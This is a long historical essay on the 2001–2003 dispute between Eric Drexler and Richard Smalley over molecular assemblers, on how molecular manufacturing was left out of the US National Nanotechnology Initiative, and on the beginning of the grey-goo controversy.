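# How the nanotechnology disputes affected the reception of Eric Drexler's work on AI

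## The 2003 exchange with Richard Smalley

Eric Drexler, an American engineer, founded the study of molecular nanotechnology, his proposal to build products by guiding individual molecules into place with nanoscale machines. He later wrote about advanced AI at the University of Oxford, and his earlier disputes over nanotechnology may have affected how readers received that work. In the best known of them, between September 2001 and December 2003, he and the chemist Richard Smalley argued in print over whether anyone could ever build an assembler, the machine at the centre of the proposal. An assembler would build a structure piece by piece, holding reactive molecules and bringing them together at chosen points. Drexler had described such machines to the general public in *Engines of Creation* (1986) and set out their physics in *Nanosystems* (1992), a technical book that grew out of his doctoral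 thesis at MIT. Smalley, who taught at Rice University, had shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering fullerenes, which are closed cages of carbon atoms, and had spent years pressing for a national programme of nanoscale research.

Smalley said that reading Drexler's book in 1991 had got him started in nanotechnology, and in 1997 he gave the keynote talk at a conference of the Foresight Institute, which Drexler had co-founded to prepare society for advanced technologies. Pescovitz interviewed him afterwards for the *Los Angeles Times* article *Scientists Pursue an Atomic Bricklayer*. Smalley called the conference crowd a fan club, fondly enough, and then raised the two difficulties he would make famous four years later, that a robot's fingers would be too fat and too sticky to build with atoms. But he also told Pescovitz that one could put a catalyst or an enzyme at the end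 of the finger, "and then I think you can do it." By 2001 his published argument no longer included this solution, and in 2003 he raised enzymes as an objection.

### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

Smalley took his doubts to a wide audience in September 2001, in *Scientific American*'s special issue on nanotechnology. His article *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots* named Drexler in its subtitle and said there that his robots would "never" arrive.

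Smalley's article included a calculation that the philosopher Otávio Bueno quotes at length in his 2004 study, *The Drexler-Smalley Debate on Nanotechnology*. Making a mole of product, say 30 grams, requires about 6 × 10²³ bonds. A single assembler adding a billion atoms a second would take 6 × 10¹⁴ seconds, or 19 million years. Assemblers would therefore be useful only if they copied themselves. An assembler made of a billion atoms could copy itself in a second. After a minute of doubling there would be 2⁶⁰ of them, about a billion billion, and together they could make the 30 grams in less than a thousandth of a second. By this calculation, Drexler's promise of abundance depended on self-replication, which was also the part that frightened people.

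The rest of Smalley's argument was about chemistry. Finney (2001), in *Re: SciAm: nano and cryonics*, typed out the central passage for a mailing list. Smalley wrote that atoms move to minimise the free energy of their surroundings, and that the electrons bonding them respond to the exact position of every nearby atom. A robot arm inserting one new atom would therefore disturb all its neighbours, and the robot would need another arm for each neighbour to control the result completely. In the 1997 interview, he had estimated that ten or twenty atoms take part in a typical reaction and that each can move in three directions, so the machine would have to manage up to sixty motions at once.

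Smalley raised two objections. The first, the "fat fingers" problem, is that the reaction takes place in a region about a nanometre (a billionth of a metre) across, and the fingers needed to control it cannot all fit there because they are made of atoms too. The second, the "sticky fingers" problem, is that the atoms of the robot's hand will bond to the atom it is holding, so the hand often cannot release it in the right spot. Smalley called both problems fundamental and concluded that self-replicating mechanical nanobots "are simply not possible in our world."

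Smalley's whole argument rests on the premise that a machine must steer each atom near the reaction separately. Drexler and seven co-authors attacked that premise within months in a rebuttal published by the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing. Two of the eight, Freitas and Merkle, later restated the case at greater length in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004). They pointed out that many reactions involve only two reactants. One can sit on a surface while a single probe tip carries the other to it. Ho and Lee had already done this with a scanning tunnelling microscope, which senses and moves atoms with a very fine needle. Some reactions surely do fail because of stickiness, as Smalley described, but it does not follow that all of them do.

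Their strongest example was the ribosome, the structure in living cells that links amino acids into proteins in a set order. It places building blocks under programmed control and has neither of the problems Smalley called fundamental, so those problems cannot be fundamental. This seems to settle that point, but it gives much less support to Drexler's own designs, because the ribosome makes the same kind of bond over and over, in water, and the finished chain then folds up by itself. Freitas and Merkle wrote that it was unclear why proteins should be the only class of structure that such methods could build. That is fair, but someone still has to show that stiff, diamond-like solids are another.

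The rebuttal also corrected a factual error. Smalley assumed a billion placements a second, but *Nanosystems* assumes about a million, and at Smalley's rate the machines would overheat and fall apart in milliseconds. The correction hurts his credibility more than his calculations, because at a million placements a second a billion-atom machine still copies itself in about seventeen minutes, and sixty doublings take less than a day.

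### Two open letters

Smalley did not answer the rebuttal in print and kept making the same points in public. On 16 April 2003 Drexler sent him an open letter, with copies to several dozen researchers, officials and journalists. In the opening sentence, he accused Smalley of publicly misrepresenting his work. Drexler wrote that he had always proposed guiding chemical synthesis by positioning reactive molecules, and never taking hold of individual atoms. He mockingly called the impossible manipulators "Smalley fingers", and observed that they solved no problem and appeared in nobody's designs. He also wrote that Smalley seemed to fear that talk of long-term dangers would endanger research money. Drexler asked him to support an independent scientific review of molecular manufacturing, meaning production by molecular machines, and closed with Smalley's own remark that scientists who call something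 impossible are probably wrong.

Smalley had not replied by summer. In *Toward closure*, a second letter dated 2 July, Drexler (2003) compared three of Smalley's statements. In 1999 Smalley had told a Senate committee that people would learn to build "one atom at a time". In 2001 he wrote that putting every atom in its place would take magic fingers. In March 2003, before the President's science advisers, he again spoke of building one atom at a time, with molecular perfection. Drexler asked whether Smalley had given up his 2001 position.

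The quotations are awkward for Smalley, though less damning than Drexler made them look. A chemist can believe in products with every atom in its proper place and still doubt that a robot arm is the way to make them. Drexler's own wording was also loose. In April he denied that his machines would manipulate individual atoms, and in July he defended "atom-by-atom control". He reconciled the two in the July letter, explaining that the aim is to decide where each atom ends up in the product, as ordinary synthesis does, without gripping each one along the way. That position is clear, but a reader of the popular accounts could easily have missed it.

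### The four letters of December 2003

Smalley replied on 1 December 2003 in *Chemical & Engineering News*, the magazine of the American Chemical Society. The editors reprinted Drexler's April letter, followed by Smalley's response, a counter from Drexler and a conclusion from Smalley. In *Nanotechnology*, Baum (2003) framed the question for the magazine's readers as whether assemblers were physically possible.

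Smalley began by apologising for any offence, thanking Drexler for the book, and saying that Foresight had done good work. He then took the April letter as a concession that fingers placing single atoms would never work, and asked whether Drexler would also agree that the argument applied to larger building blocks. Smalley argued that a reactive molecule would need even more fingers than a single atom because it has several atoms to keep in order.

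Drexler answered the "fingers" objection directly. He wrote that when two molecules meet, their atoms stay bonded to their neighbours. These bonds hold each atom, so nothing else has to grip it, and "talk of additional, impossible control has been a distraction." Smalley never returned to this objection, which had made the dispute famous, and Drexler had the better of the argument over it.

By then, Smalley had changed his argument and was asking what an assembler would use if it had no fingers. He quoted Drexler as saying that it would use something "like enzymes and ribosomes", and agreed that such a thing could do precise chemistry. But he had misread Drexler, who wrote that assemblers, like enzymes and ribosomes, neither have nor need the fingers, not that they contain enzymes. The mistake shaped the rest of the exchange. Even Bueno, in the most careful study of the letters, repeats it,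 treating the use of enzymes as something Drexler had acknowledged.

Smalley asked where the machine would get its enzymes, whether it would contain a living cell, and how it would pick the right enzyme, hold it, detect when it was damaged, and correct its errors. He said that enzymes work in water, and that a machine that works in water cannot make anything that is unstable there, which rules out crystals of silicon, steel, copper, aluminium and most of what modern technology depends on. A machine that works without water, he argued, would need a kind of chemistry that has eluded chemists "for centuries", and he asked Drexler to describe it.

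Drexler replied by describing a factory instead of a robot. In his account, conveyors in a nanofactory carry molecular parts, computers direct the motion, and positioning devices of different sizes join small parts into larger ones. The factory contains no enzymes, living cells or swarms of replicating nanobots. At the smallest scale, parts are joined by mechanosynthesis, chemistry in which a machine controls where molecules meet and react. Drexler said engineers would handle damage and errors as they do in any factory, with measures such as spare capacity and safety margins. He referred Smalley to *Nanosystems* for the rest.

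Bueno judges that this reply addressed neither side of the dilemma and only retreated from chemistry to mechanics. That is a little harsh, because Drexler did say how chemistry without a solvent might work. He wrote that chemical groups fixed next to the reacting ones can imitate the effects of solvent and catalyst, and that a machine can press reactants together in the best alignment more than a trillion times a second. He also claimed that positional control could make synthetic steps as reliable as the switching of a computer. The letter itself gave no worked example.

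The claim about reliability rests on ordinary physics. Heat makes a molecule on the end of a stiff tool jitter, but the tool has to bend for the molecule to reach the wrong site. If bending that far takes energy *E*, the chance of finding the tool there falls roughly as exp(−*E*/*kT*), where *T* is the temperature and *k* is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature, *kT* is about 0.026 electronvolts. If *E* is 0.7 electronvolts, a fraction of the strength of a carbon–carbon bond, the chance is one or two in a trillion. A stiff enough machine can therefore keep molecules away from places where they should not react.

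In his last letter, Smalley argued that a robot arm's stiffness alone cannot make molecules react in the right way, even once they are in the right place. A reaction follows a path through the positions of all the atoms involved, and a robot arm pushes along only a few of the directions in which those atoms can move. He wrote that pushing two molecules together will make something happen, but usually not the intended reaction. Drexler had said that in such cases one picks other conditions or another target. Smalley replied that he had never seen a convincing argument that the list of reactions that work is "anything but a very, very short list."

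The technical dispute ended with neither man saying how many reactions a mechanically positioned tool could perform. The published exchange included one possible example, a diagram from Drexler of a tool that inserts a carbon atom into a strained molecule, twists by 90 degrees to break one bond and pulls away to break another. Smalley did not discuss it. Merkle and a colleague had published quantum-chemical calculations in 1998 supporting a closely related reaction, deposition on a diamond surface. Such calculations are evidence, though weaker than a laboratory reaction, and one example does not show that many reactions are possible.

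Smalley was wrong about water, but the correction came after the exchange had ended. In his final letter, he argued that any enzyme-like tool needs a liquid, and that for known enzymes the liquid must be water. The Foresight Institute's *Is the Revolution Real?*, a reply to the exchange, pointed out that Zaks and Klibanov had reported in 1984 that enzymes could work in dry organic solvents, and that some enzymes act on vapours without any liquid. Oddly, Drexler did not raise these findings in his counter, although his 1994 review article discusses them and he had cited it in his April letter. They would have refuted the claim that enzymes need water but would not have shown that any enzyme can make silicon or steel, so the range of possible products would have remained an open question.

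Drexler asked for an independent review in his April letter and again in his reply to Smalley. Smalley also left this request unanswered in both of his letters.

### How others judged it

On 26 January 2004 the magazine printed four pages of letters from eight readers under the title *Drexler and Smalley*, subtitled "Views from the gallery" (Appelman, Phoenix and colleagues, 2004). One of the eight, Chris Phoenix, was then working with Drexler on factory designs that do without self-replication, so he was not a neutral reader. Kenneth Chang of *The New York Times* had already compared the exchange to an old *Saturday Night Live* routine in which two commentators trade insults while supposedly debating politics.

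Drexler's allies thought he had won. The inventor and futurist Kurzweil (2003), in *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly*, wrote that Smalley's denial of both the technology's promise and its danger would backfire. The Foresight Institute overstated Smalley's position when it announced that he had conceded the central scientific issue by accepting that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry. Smalley had said as much to a reporter in 1997, and in 2003 he granted it only to argue that such a machine could make very little.

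Steven Edwards made a more useful criticism in *The Nanotech Pioneers* (2006), noting that *Nanosystems* contains no blueprint for an assembler. It specifies a manipulator arm of about four million atoms without saying which atoms they are or how anyone would put them together. If so, Smalley and Drexler were arguing about a machine that nobody had specified, and it is hard to see how either could have won outright. Freitas and Merkle drew the opposite lesson from the same gap. They argued that one working design is enough to prove something feasible, but proving it impossible requires showing that every design fails, which Smalley had not done. Their logic is sound, but it answers only the claim that an assembler can never be built, not the objection that nobody knows how to build one.

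Bueno explains the deadlock by incommensurability, a term from the philosophy of science for rival positions that share no common standard by which to judge them. Drexler worked as a theoretical engineer, and for him it was enough to show that a device broke no physical law; construction could come later. Smalley worked as a laboratory chemist, and for him a claim of possibility meant little until someone could say what to do in the laboratory, so each man met only his own standard. Bueno finds common ground in their agreement that nobody could build or control anything at this scale without the right microscopes. On that basis he judges Smalley's demand for detectable results the more adequate approach, though he adds that this does not establish Smalley's criticism of assemblers. Even this limited conclusion is disputable, since someone who needs instruments to build a machine can still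 be able to calculate beforehand whether it could work.

Bensaude-Vincent (2004), in *Two Cultures of Nanotechnology?*, saw more in common between the camps than they did. Both took living systems as their model and described them as machines, but they differed strikingly on what sort of machine a living thing is. This fits the letters well, since Drexler saw the ribosome as a programmable assembly line, while Smalley saw it as a large, flexible catalyst that depends on its surroundings.

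In a sociological study, *Bounding an emerging technology*, Kaplan and Radin (2011, *Social Studies of Science*) ask how the quarrel came to look like a scientific controversy with two sides. They class *Chemical & Engineering News* as "para-scientific" media, meaning publications that are close to the formal journals but also address other audiences. In their account, Drexler and Smalley each used the magazine to draw the boundary of the field, while its staff used the two men to turn complicated uncertainties about nanotechnology into two opposed views. The controversy drew readers, and Kaplan and Radin hold that it influenced policy and research agendas.

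The 2003 feature presented the letters between Drexler and Smalley as an exclusive in which two advocates "square off", and it included a yes-or-no question about machines that neither man had defined. The order of the letters probably also hurt Drexler. Chemists who didn't know the earlier history first read his angry letter, written eight months before as a challenge, and then Smalley's courteous reply. Smalley also had the last word.

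### The technical question by 2026

No laboratory has reported a working assembler or nanofactory. Freitas and Merkle suggested that a molecular assembler might arrive between 2015 and 2019, based on the 45 years between the first hand-operated artificial replicator and the first automatic one. Kurzweil expected molecular assembly to be used against poverty and disease by the 2020s.

Don Eigler's team at IBM spelled out the company's name in individual xenon atoms in 1989, well before Smalley wrote. In 2008 a group in Osaka used the tip of an atomic force microscope to swap individual silicon and tin atoms at room temperature, and physicists have since made transistors around single phosphorus atoms placed in silicon. These results count against the general form of Smalley's sticky-fingers objection, because a tip can pick up an atom and release it where the operator wants. But the methods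 are slow and produce patterns on carefully prepared surfaces. Nobody has used them to build a complex three-dimensional object, let alone another tip.

Chemists have also built molecular machines. The 2016 Nobel Prize in Chemistry went to Jean-Pierre Sauvage, Fraser Stoddart and Ben Feringa for molecules with controllable moving parts. In 2013 David Leigh's group in Manchester made a small ring-shaped machine that travels along a molecular thread and joins the amino acids on it in order, like a crude artificial version of the ribosome. This work supports Drexler's broad claim that people can design molecules that do mechanical work. But the machines developed from the solution chemistry that Smalley knew. They mostly run in liquid, driven by heat and chemical fuel, and have nothing like a conveyor or a rigid arm.

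Protein design is the field that AI has changed most. David Baker received half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for designing proteins by computer, and Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind shared the other half for predicting protein structures with AI. Designers now use generative AI models to propose proteins that have no natural counterpart, and in 2025 Baker's group reported enzymes designed this way that carry out a multistep reaction. Drexler has a real claim to foresight here, because his first paper on the subject, in 1981, proposed designed proteins as a route to molecular machinery, and his 2003 counter to Smalley listed protein engineering among the fields that would lead there. But designed enzymes also fit Smalley's argument that the robot arm would need an enzyme at its end. They vindicate the first step of Drexler's plan, which the two men disagreed about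 least. It is still unclear whether dry, machine-guided chemistry can make a wide range of solid materials, and Smalley's "very, very short list" has grown slowly.

### What it did to Drexler's standing

In his last letter, Smalley wrote that Drexler was living in "a pretend world where atoms go where you want", and that Drexler's failure to supply a working strategy amounted to silent agreement that the idea could not work. He then described a talk he had recently given to about 700 middle and high school students near Houston, who had been asked beforehand to write essays on why they were "nanogeeks". Of the thirty best essays, which he read, nearly half assumed that self-replicating nanobots were possible, and most of the writers were deeply worried about them. "You and people around you have scared our children," he wrote, and he called on other chemists to help undo the damage.

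Thirty prize essays were weak evidence of what children in general believed, and weaker evidence of who had frightened them. By then, Bill Joy's essay in *Wired* and Michael Crichton's novel *Prey* had brought the idea of runaway replicators to far more people than Drexler's books were reaching. Even so, Smalley's accusation turned a dispute about reaction paths into one about responsibility. It also made Drexler, who had always presented himself as warning society in good time, look like someone spreading unfounded fears.

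Smalley had used similar language before. The Foresight Institute's *Richard Smalley derides concept of nanobots* records that he called nanobots "an impossible, childish fantasy" in a US government report on the social effects of nanotechnology. In 2003 he was addressing Drexler directly, in the American Chemical Society's magazine, as a Nobel laureate and a leading spokesman for the federal programme from which molecular manufacturing was being excluded. Bueno remarks that chemists could be expected to accept Smalley's assessment because they generally share his standards of evidence. Drexler held no university chair, and his degree was in a field he had largely founded himself. Readers without time to assess the argument about enzymes could still compare the two men's credentials. James von Ehr, who supported Drexler and had founded Zyvex to pursue molecular manufacturing, said afterwards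 that Drexler "didn't do himself any favors" by fighting a Nobel prizewinner.

Drexler's own conduct probably further damaged his reputation. He opened by accusing Smalley of misrepresenting his work, speculated about Smalley's motives and warned of unilateral disarmament. The magazine's readers mainly wanted to know which chemical reactions he had in mind, but he cited his book instead of giving the worked synthesis a chemist would have looked for.

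No one surveyed chemists before and after the dispute, so any fall in Drexler's reputation was never measured. Some chemists had thought little of his circle well before 2001; Smalley told Pescovitz in 1997 that chemists had at first taken the field for a lunatic fringe. In the exchange, Smalley charged that Drexler theorised about machines he could not show how to build and that he alarmed the public about them. Both charges were easy to remember, and others could cite them as the verdict of an eminent scientist. Smalley died in October 2005 without revising that verdict. Drexler had the letters reprinted in full in the twentieth-anniversary edition of *Engines of Creation*, with Kurzweil's defence of Drexler placed after Smalley's final reply.

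## How molecular manufacturing was left out of the US nanotechnology programme

### Doubts before there was a programme

Many scientists had dismissed Drexler long before Smalley attacked him in print. The science writer Ed Regis collected their remarks in his 1995 book *Nano*. Calvin Quate, a Stanford engineer who helped invent the atomic force microscope, thought Drexler was too far out to take seriously. Philip Barth of Hewlett-Packard called him "a flake". Shalom Wind of IBM and the Princeton chemist Kurt Mislow both compared his ideas to science fiction.

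Other critics gave Regis a reason, usually that nobody knew how to make the machines. George Whitesides, who chaired Harvard's chemistry department, objected that "assembler" was only a name for something you don't know how to do. The physicist Sheldon Glashow thought the designs were kooky only in assuming that anyone could build them. But Regis found almost no substantive criticism of Drexler's technical claims from the years before *Nanosystems* came out in 1992.

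Drexler also had admirers, including the roboticist Hans Moravec, who reviewed *Engines of Creation* and agreed that construction at the atomic scale was inevitable. At a hearing in 1992, Al Gore, then a senator, asked Drexler what to expect by 2010. Drexler disliked giving dates, but he said that fifteen years "would not be surprising" for major, large-scale applications. None had appeared by 2007, fifteen years later.

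By the late 1990s well-known scientists were coming to the Foresight Institute's conferences. MIT Technology Review's *Moses of the Nanoworld* (1999) describes the November 1998 meeting. The physicist Steven Chu, a Nobel laureate, gave the keynote, and more than 120 of the roughly 300 registrants came from universities or government laboratories. Drexler attacked his critics in his lunchtime speech. He said there was no controversy about who was right, and joked that he had never been turned down for a federal grant because he had never applied for one. He also called it a "national disgrace" that US health policy left out cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them later. The audience listened politely and nobody argued.

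The profile describes a field that was leaving Drexler behind. Whitesides said that enthusiasm for Drexler's ideas had not grown, and had perhaps shrunk, as real expertise in building at the nanoscale increased. Smalley credited Drexler's books with "a tremendous effect" but thought him "almost a bystander" by then. Journalists chose whom to quote, and nobody surveyed the field. Still, the doubts came from chemists, physicists and engineers in industry and universities, and most of these doubts were on record years before the government offered large new sums for nanotechnology.

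### A broad programme

President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative (NNI) at the California Institute of Technology on 21 January 2000. His speech, published as *Remarks at the California Institute of Technology in Pasadena, California* (2000), repeated a question the physicist Richard Feynman had asked there in 1959, about what would follow if we could "arrange the atoms one by one". Drexler had long presented his work as the continuation of Feynman's idea, so his followers could hear the speech as an endorsement. But none of Clinton's examples requires an assembler. They were a material with ten times the strength of steel, a device the size of a sugar cube that holds the contents of the Library of Congress, and the detection of tumours only a few cells across.

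The White House document *President Clinton's Budget Makes Investments in National Nanotechnology Initiative* (2000) put the request for the initiative's first year at $497 million, up from $270 million. The National Science Foundation would get $217 million of it, the Department of Defense $110 million and the Department of Energy $96 million. About 70 per cent of the new money would go to university research.

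The NNI coordinates research that the agencies fund separately and awards no grants itself, as the National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006) explains. The NNI's official definition of nanotechnology begins with research and development at the atomic, molecular or macromolecular level, on a scale of roughly 1 to 100 nanometres. This definition was so wide that much existing chemistry and materials science counted as nanotechnology. The House Committee on Science's *Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003* (2003) gave sunscreen that blocks ultraviolet light as an example of a product already on the market.

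A broad programme had practical advantages for its founders. Lane and Kalil, who had both worked on the NNI in Clinton's White House, wrote that the initiative could help revitalise the physical sciences and engineering because it built on condensed-matter physics, materials science and chemistry. They also argued that government should support risky long-term research that companies would not pay for. Clinton had likewise said at Caltech that federal money mattered precisely because some of the goals would take twenty years or more.

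Molecular manufacturing formally fitted the programme's definition of nanotechnology and its long time horizon, so an agency could have funded experiments in mechanosynthesis without any change in the rules. But the money went through agencies that already had their own applicants and reviewers, presumably mostly from the established sciences. Drexler's circle had few laboratory chemists to put forward, so his proposal could go unfunded without anyone deciding to exclude it.

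### The study that Congress dropped

An explicit decision came in 2003, when Congress set out to write the NNI into law. Sherwood Boehlert, who chaired the House Committee on Science, introduced a bill in February with fellow representative Mike Honda. On 9 April the committee held a hearing on the social implications of nanotechnology. Witnesses included Kurzweil and Christine Peterson, the Foresight Institute's president. According to the committee's summary, Peterson suggested that the technical community do a feasibility study. On 1 May Representative David Wu proposed an amendment calling for one, and the committee adopted it by voice vote.

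The amended bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003* (2003), set out the task under the heading "Study on Molecular Manufacturing". Within three years, the National Academy of Sciences would examine the current state of the technology, identify the main scientific and technical barriers, review relevant research, and try to reach a consensus on whether molecular manufacturing was feasible. If it was, the Academy would estimate when commercial-scale production might be possible and recommend a research agenda. Drexler had asked Smalley to support this sort of independent review in his open letter of 16 April, two weeks before the committee's vote.

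Section 5(b) of the final law, the *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003), orders a different study. The House had wanted to know the technical feasibility of "the manufacture of materials and devices at the molecular scale". In the final text, Congress put the words "molecular self-assembly for" in front of that phrase, changed the heading to match and deleted the four tasks. In self-assembly, which chemists had already been doing for years, molecules of suitable shape come together on their own, as they do in a growing crystal, without a machine to position them.

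The Foresight Institute's *TNT Weekly deletion of MNT study from nano bill is a farce* reproduces a passage in which Paul Holister and Tim Harper, who wrote an industry newsletter, mocked the result by comparing it to a study of whether a sharp knife can sharpen a stick. They had at first assumed that politicians had confused self-assembly with assemblers. The journalist Howard Lovy disagreed in *Nano's got a brand-new bag* (2003), concluding from the earlier House text that people who understood the subject had chosen the new wording on purpose.

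A comparison of the two texts supports Lovy. The House bill also ordered a study of safe nanotechnology, whose first topics were self-replicating machines and their release into the environment. Congress renamed this a study of "responsible development" and kept both topics, along with the use of nanotechnology in developing artificial intelligence. It dropped only one topic, "distribution of molecular manufacturing development". So the drafters removed the phrase "molecular manufacturing" from both studies but left self-replicating machines in. A columnist at the time, quoted in the Foresight Institute's *NanoBusiness Alliance spokesman attacks MNT*, wrongly thought that someone had replaced the word "replication" with "assembly" to leave Drexler out, when replication is still in the text one paragraph further down.

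Lovy later learned who had objected. His column in Semiconductor Digest, *Nano re-created in business's image; is this the best of all futures?*, draws on an interview with Nathan Tinker, executive vice president of the NanoBusiness Alliance, a trade association for nanotechnology companies. Tinker said that in the autumn the Alliance's leaders had told the staff of Senator John McCain, whose committee was handling the Senate bill, that the House's section on molecular manufacturing and self-replicating machines was troublesome. *Molecular Nanotechnology* (Rawstern, 2003), a compilation by a supporter of the original study, quotes Tinker's reason, which was that the government should concentrate on technologies with "relatively demonstrable market potential in the next 15 years or so" and a better return on investment. This was close to the reverse of the case Clinton had made for the programme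 in 2000.

Mark Modzelewski, who ran the Alliance, was well placed to be heard, having testified before the U.S. Senate (2002) on nanotechnology a year earlier. He ridiculed the idea that a "devious cabal" had removed the study, but did not regret the outcome. He told the columnist that neither scientists nor Congress had any interest in "playing with Drexler's futuristic sci-fi notions", and that he doubted the new study would look at molecular manufacturing, given who would influence it.

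Tinker's account shows that the Alliance asked for the change, but not that its request was decisive. Negotiators had to merge two different bills anyway. The American Institute of Physics had listed the manufacturing study among the features of the House bill, while the Senate bill set up two research centres. The letters between Drexler and Smalley cannot have changed the wording, because *Chemical & Engineering News* printed them on 1 December, after the Senate had passed the final text on 18 November and the House on 20 November. Smalley's articles and speeches of the previous two years may have contributed to the change, but no one involved has been quoted as saying so.

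### What the National Research Council concluded

A committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, reviewed the NNI and held a workshop on self-assembly in February 2005. Its chapter on the subject, *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006), quickly concludes that self-assembly is feasible for making materials, such as semi-permeable membranes, and simple devices, such as medical sensors. The committee then chose to consider whether anyone could build manufacturing systems that make complex products with molecular precision, a question Congress had removed from the review.

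Simple self-assembly has no way to correct errors, so the chance of a fault grows with the number of parts. If each joining step fails one time in a thousand, a product that needs ten thousand steps will be perfect about once in 22,000 attempts. Factories and living cells avoid this by sorting, purifying and constraining the parts. The committee found no clear line between self-assembly that uses these methods and more elaborate manufacturing, so it had to look at both.

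The committee was fairly encouraging about current technology. Researchers had used a microscope tip to remove selected hydrogen atoms, one at a time, from a silicon surface, and the committee saw no fundamental physical barrier to patterning at the atomic scale. Chip makers were then working at 90 nanometres, and if they kept halving the feature size every five years, they would reach the atomic scale in about forty years. But the committee also described a vast gap between those slow experiments and a production line.

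The committee then turned to Drexler's proposals, citing his 1981 paper, *Engines of Creation* and *Nanosystems*. It accepted that the technical arguments used established science, but had trouble judging them because so few of the key ideas had been demonstrated experimentally. Computer modelling can show that a tool would be stable without showing how to make it, and the committee said that such arguments did not yet amount to a research plan. It placed the work "outside the mainstream" of both science, which looks for new knowledge, and engineering, which usually designs things that people can build fairly soon. It compared the work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's analysis of space travel by rocket, published in 1903.

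The committee concluded that nobody could reliably predict the range of reactions such systems would eventually perform, or their error rates, speed and efficiency. This was much milder than Smalley's verdict that the list of workable reactions was very short. The committee recommended that researchers define the basic experiments on which the long-term goal depended and carry out proof-of-principle studies that would be valuable in their own right. It also recommended funding investigators who could produce experimental demonstrations tied to the theoretical models.

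The Foresight Institute's *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing* welcomed the review as quite good by the standards of earlier reports from Washington. A sceptic could answer that the committee still saw no research plan after twenty years of theory. The committee gave no estimate of when molecular manufacturing might arrive and no detailed agenda, both of which the House had wanted if the technology proved feasible. A study under the House's wording would probably have stopped at much the same point, because the same evidence would have been missing. But it would have had a clear official mandate and given Drexler's allies a public hearing they had asked for.

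### Why it was left out

In his 2004 essay *Nanotechnology: From Feynman to Funding*, Drexler argued that a very broad definition of nanotechnology had let specialists from many fields use Feynman's prestige to promote unrelated work. He wrote that the leaders of the resulting coalition then tried to exclude Feynman's actual idea from the field, because they misunderstood it and feared that public worry about its dangers would threaten their funding. J. Storrs Hall, a computer scientist who once led the Foresight Institute, argues in his book *Where Is My Flying Car?* that materials scientists took over the name "nanotechnology" and discredited the original field to win the funding.

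The claim about the name is largely right. The founders of the NNI wanted money for chemistry and materials science, and they used Feynman's question to get it. Adam Keiper went further in The New Atlantis in 2004, arguing that politicians were paying for nanotechnology because they believed in Drexler's version of it. He quoted Representative Michael Burgess, who had told the House that the country was moving towards "an age of self-replication". Some members clearly did think this way. But the committee that wrote the House bill justified it mainly by pointing to computer chips, medicine and new materials, and those reasons could have been enough for Congress.

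It is harder to show that rivals discredited Drexler to win grants. The scientists who spoke to Regis had rejected Drexler's ideas well before there was an NNI budget, and Drexler said in 1998 that he was not competing for federal money. The study would have cost very little. A favourable result might have led to later funding for him, which gave other researchers some reason to oppose it, but the only documented lobbying came from a trade association.

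Fear of bad publicity is a better explanation for the Alliance's behaviour. Glenn Reynolds, a law professor who sided with Drexler, wrote that business people found advanced nanotechnology "spooky" and worried that talk of runaway replicators would get in the way of selling products. Modzelewski denied this, saying he spent little time worrying about science fiction. The final Act only partly fits this explanation, because its list of topics for study still included self-replicating machines. Since Tinker had named those machines as part of the problem, the Alliance may have won only part of what it wanted. Keiper also thought the strategy was flawed, because an official study would have been the best way to put an end to Drexler's ideas if they were only frightening fantasies.

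Scientific doubts about molecular manufacturing explain its lack of research money better than they explain the cancellation of the study in 2003. From the early 1990s to 2006, critics repeatedly objected that nobody could say how to make the first machine, and the National Research Council found the same gap when it examined the proposals itself. An agency with limited funds could reasonably prefer a chemist with an experiment to a theorist with a design. But doubt about a proposal is an ordinary reason to study it, and the doubters who helped to cancel the study gave reasons that concerned markets.

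*How Nanotechnology Survived The Failure of Its Metaphor*, an essay by a writer who studied nanotechnology and began on Drexler's side, argues that results have since vindicated the chemists. Its examples include quantum dots, tiny crystals whose colour depends on their size and which are now used in television screens, and the lipid nanoparticles that carry mRNA vaccines into cells. Its highest estimate of the NNI's funding since 2001 is a little over $45 billion. The successes show that this money was not wasted, but they are much weaker evidence of what mechanosynthesis research would have produced with a small share of it, because that research was never funded on such a scale.

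### What the exclusion cost Drexler

The Act authorised about $3.7 billion across five agencies for 2005 to 2008, but reserved none of it for molecular manufacturing. Nobody can calculate how much Drexler lost as a result, because he had not been applying for grants and the authorised sums were only ceilings on what Congress might later provide. The more plausible loss was of an official finding that the subject deserved research, which other scientists could have cited in their own grant applications.

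Drexler also lost the chance of a research community. Grants pay for doctoral students, who become the next applicants and reviewers, and the Act provided for new interdisciplinary centres where such people could meet. Chemists and physicists built careers around the NNI, while Drexler stayed with small private organisations, chiefly the Foresight Institute and the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing, and most of his closest colleagues were computer scientists. Molecular manufacturing lacked the "meaningful connections" between the relevant scientific communities that the National Research Council called for. Without laboratories working on the problem, his theory had little chance of getting the experimental support his critics demanded.

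The exclusion also affected Drexler's reputation. Once the official programme had taken over the word "nanotechnology", he sounded like an outsider to the field he had made famous when he used the word in its older sense. Modzelewski, whose trade association's members depended on the new meaning, wrote to Reynolds in early 2004 that Drexler's writings were "comic relief". The Alliance's insults probably didn't change many chemists' minds, but politicians and reporters heard from the Alliance too.

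Any link between these events and Drexler's later work on AI is an inference. With a funded laboratory and a university post in molecular manufacturing, he would have had less reason to move to the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford research institute where he wrote his main report on AI. But he had already written about AI in *Engines of Creation*, which appeared fourteen years before the NNI and has a chapter on thinking machines. He was also still making the case for nanotechnology a decade after 2003, in *Radical Abundance* (2013), under the name "atomically precise manufacturing". The dates fit a gradual change of interest at least as well as a forced one.

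## Grey goo, from the 1986 warning to the 2004 retreat

In a few paragraphs of *Engines of Creation* (1986), Drexler warned that machines able to copy themselves might escape into nature and destroy living things. The passage brought self-replicating machines into public debate, and Congress kept them on its list of topics for study in 2003. The scenario, known as grey goo, became the most famous idea in nanotechnology and the hardest one for Drexler to distance himself from. In June 2004 he and Chris Phoenix published a paper arguing that molecular manufacturing did not require such machines, and newspapers reported that Drexler had changed his mind.

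### The warning in *Engines of Creation*

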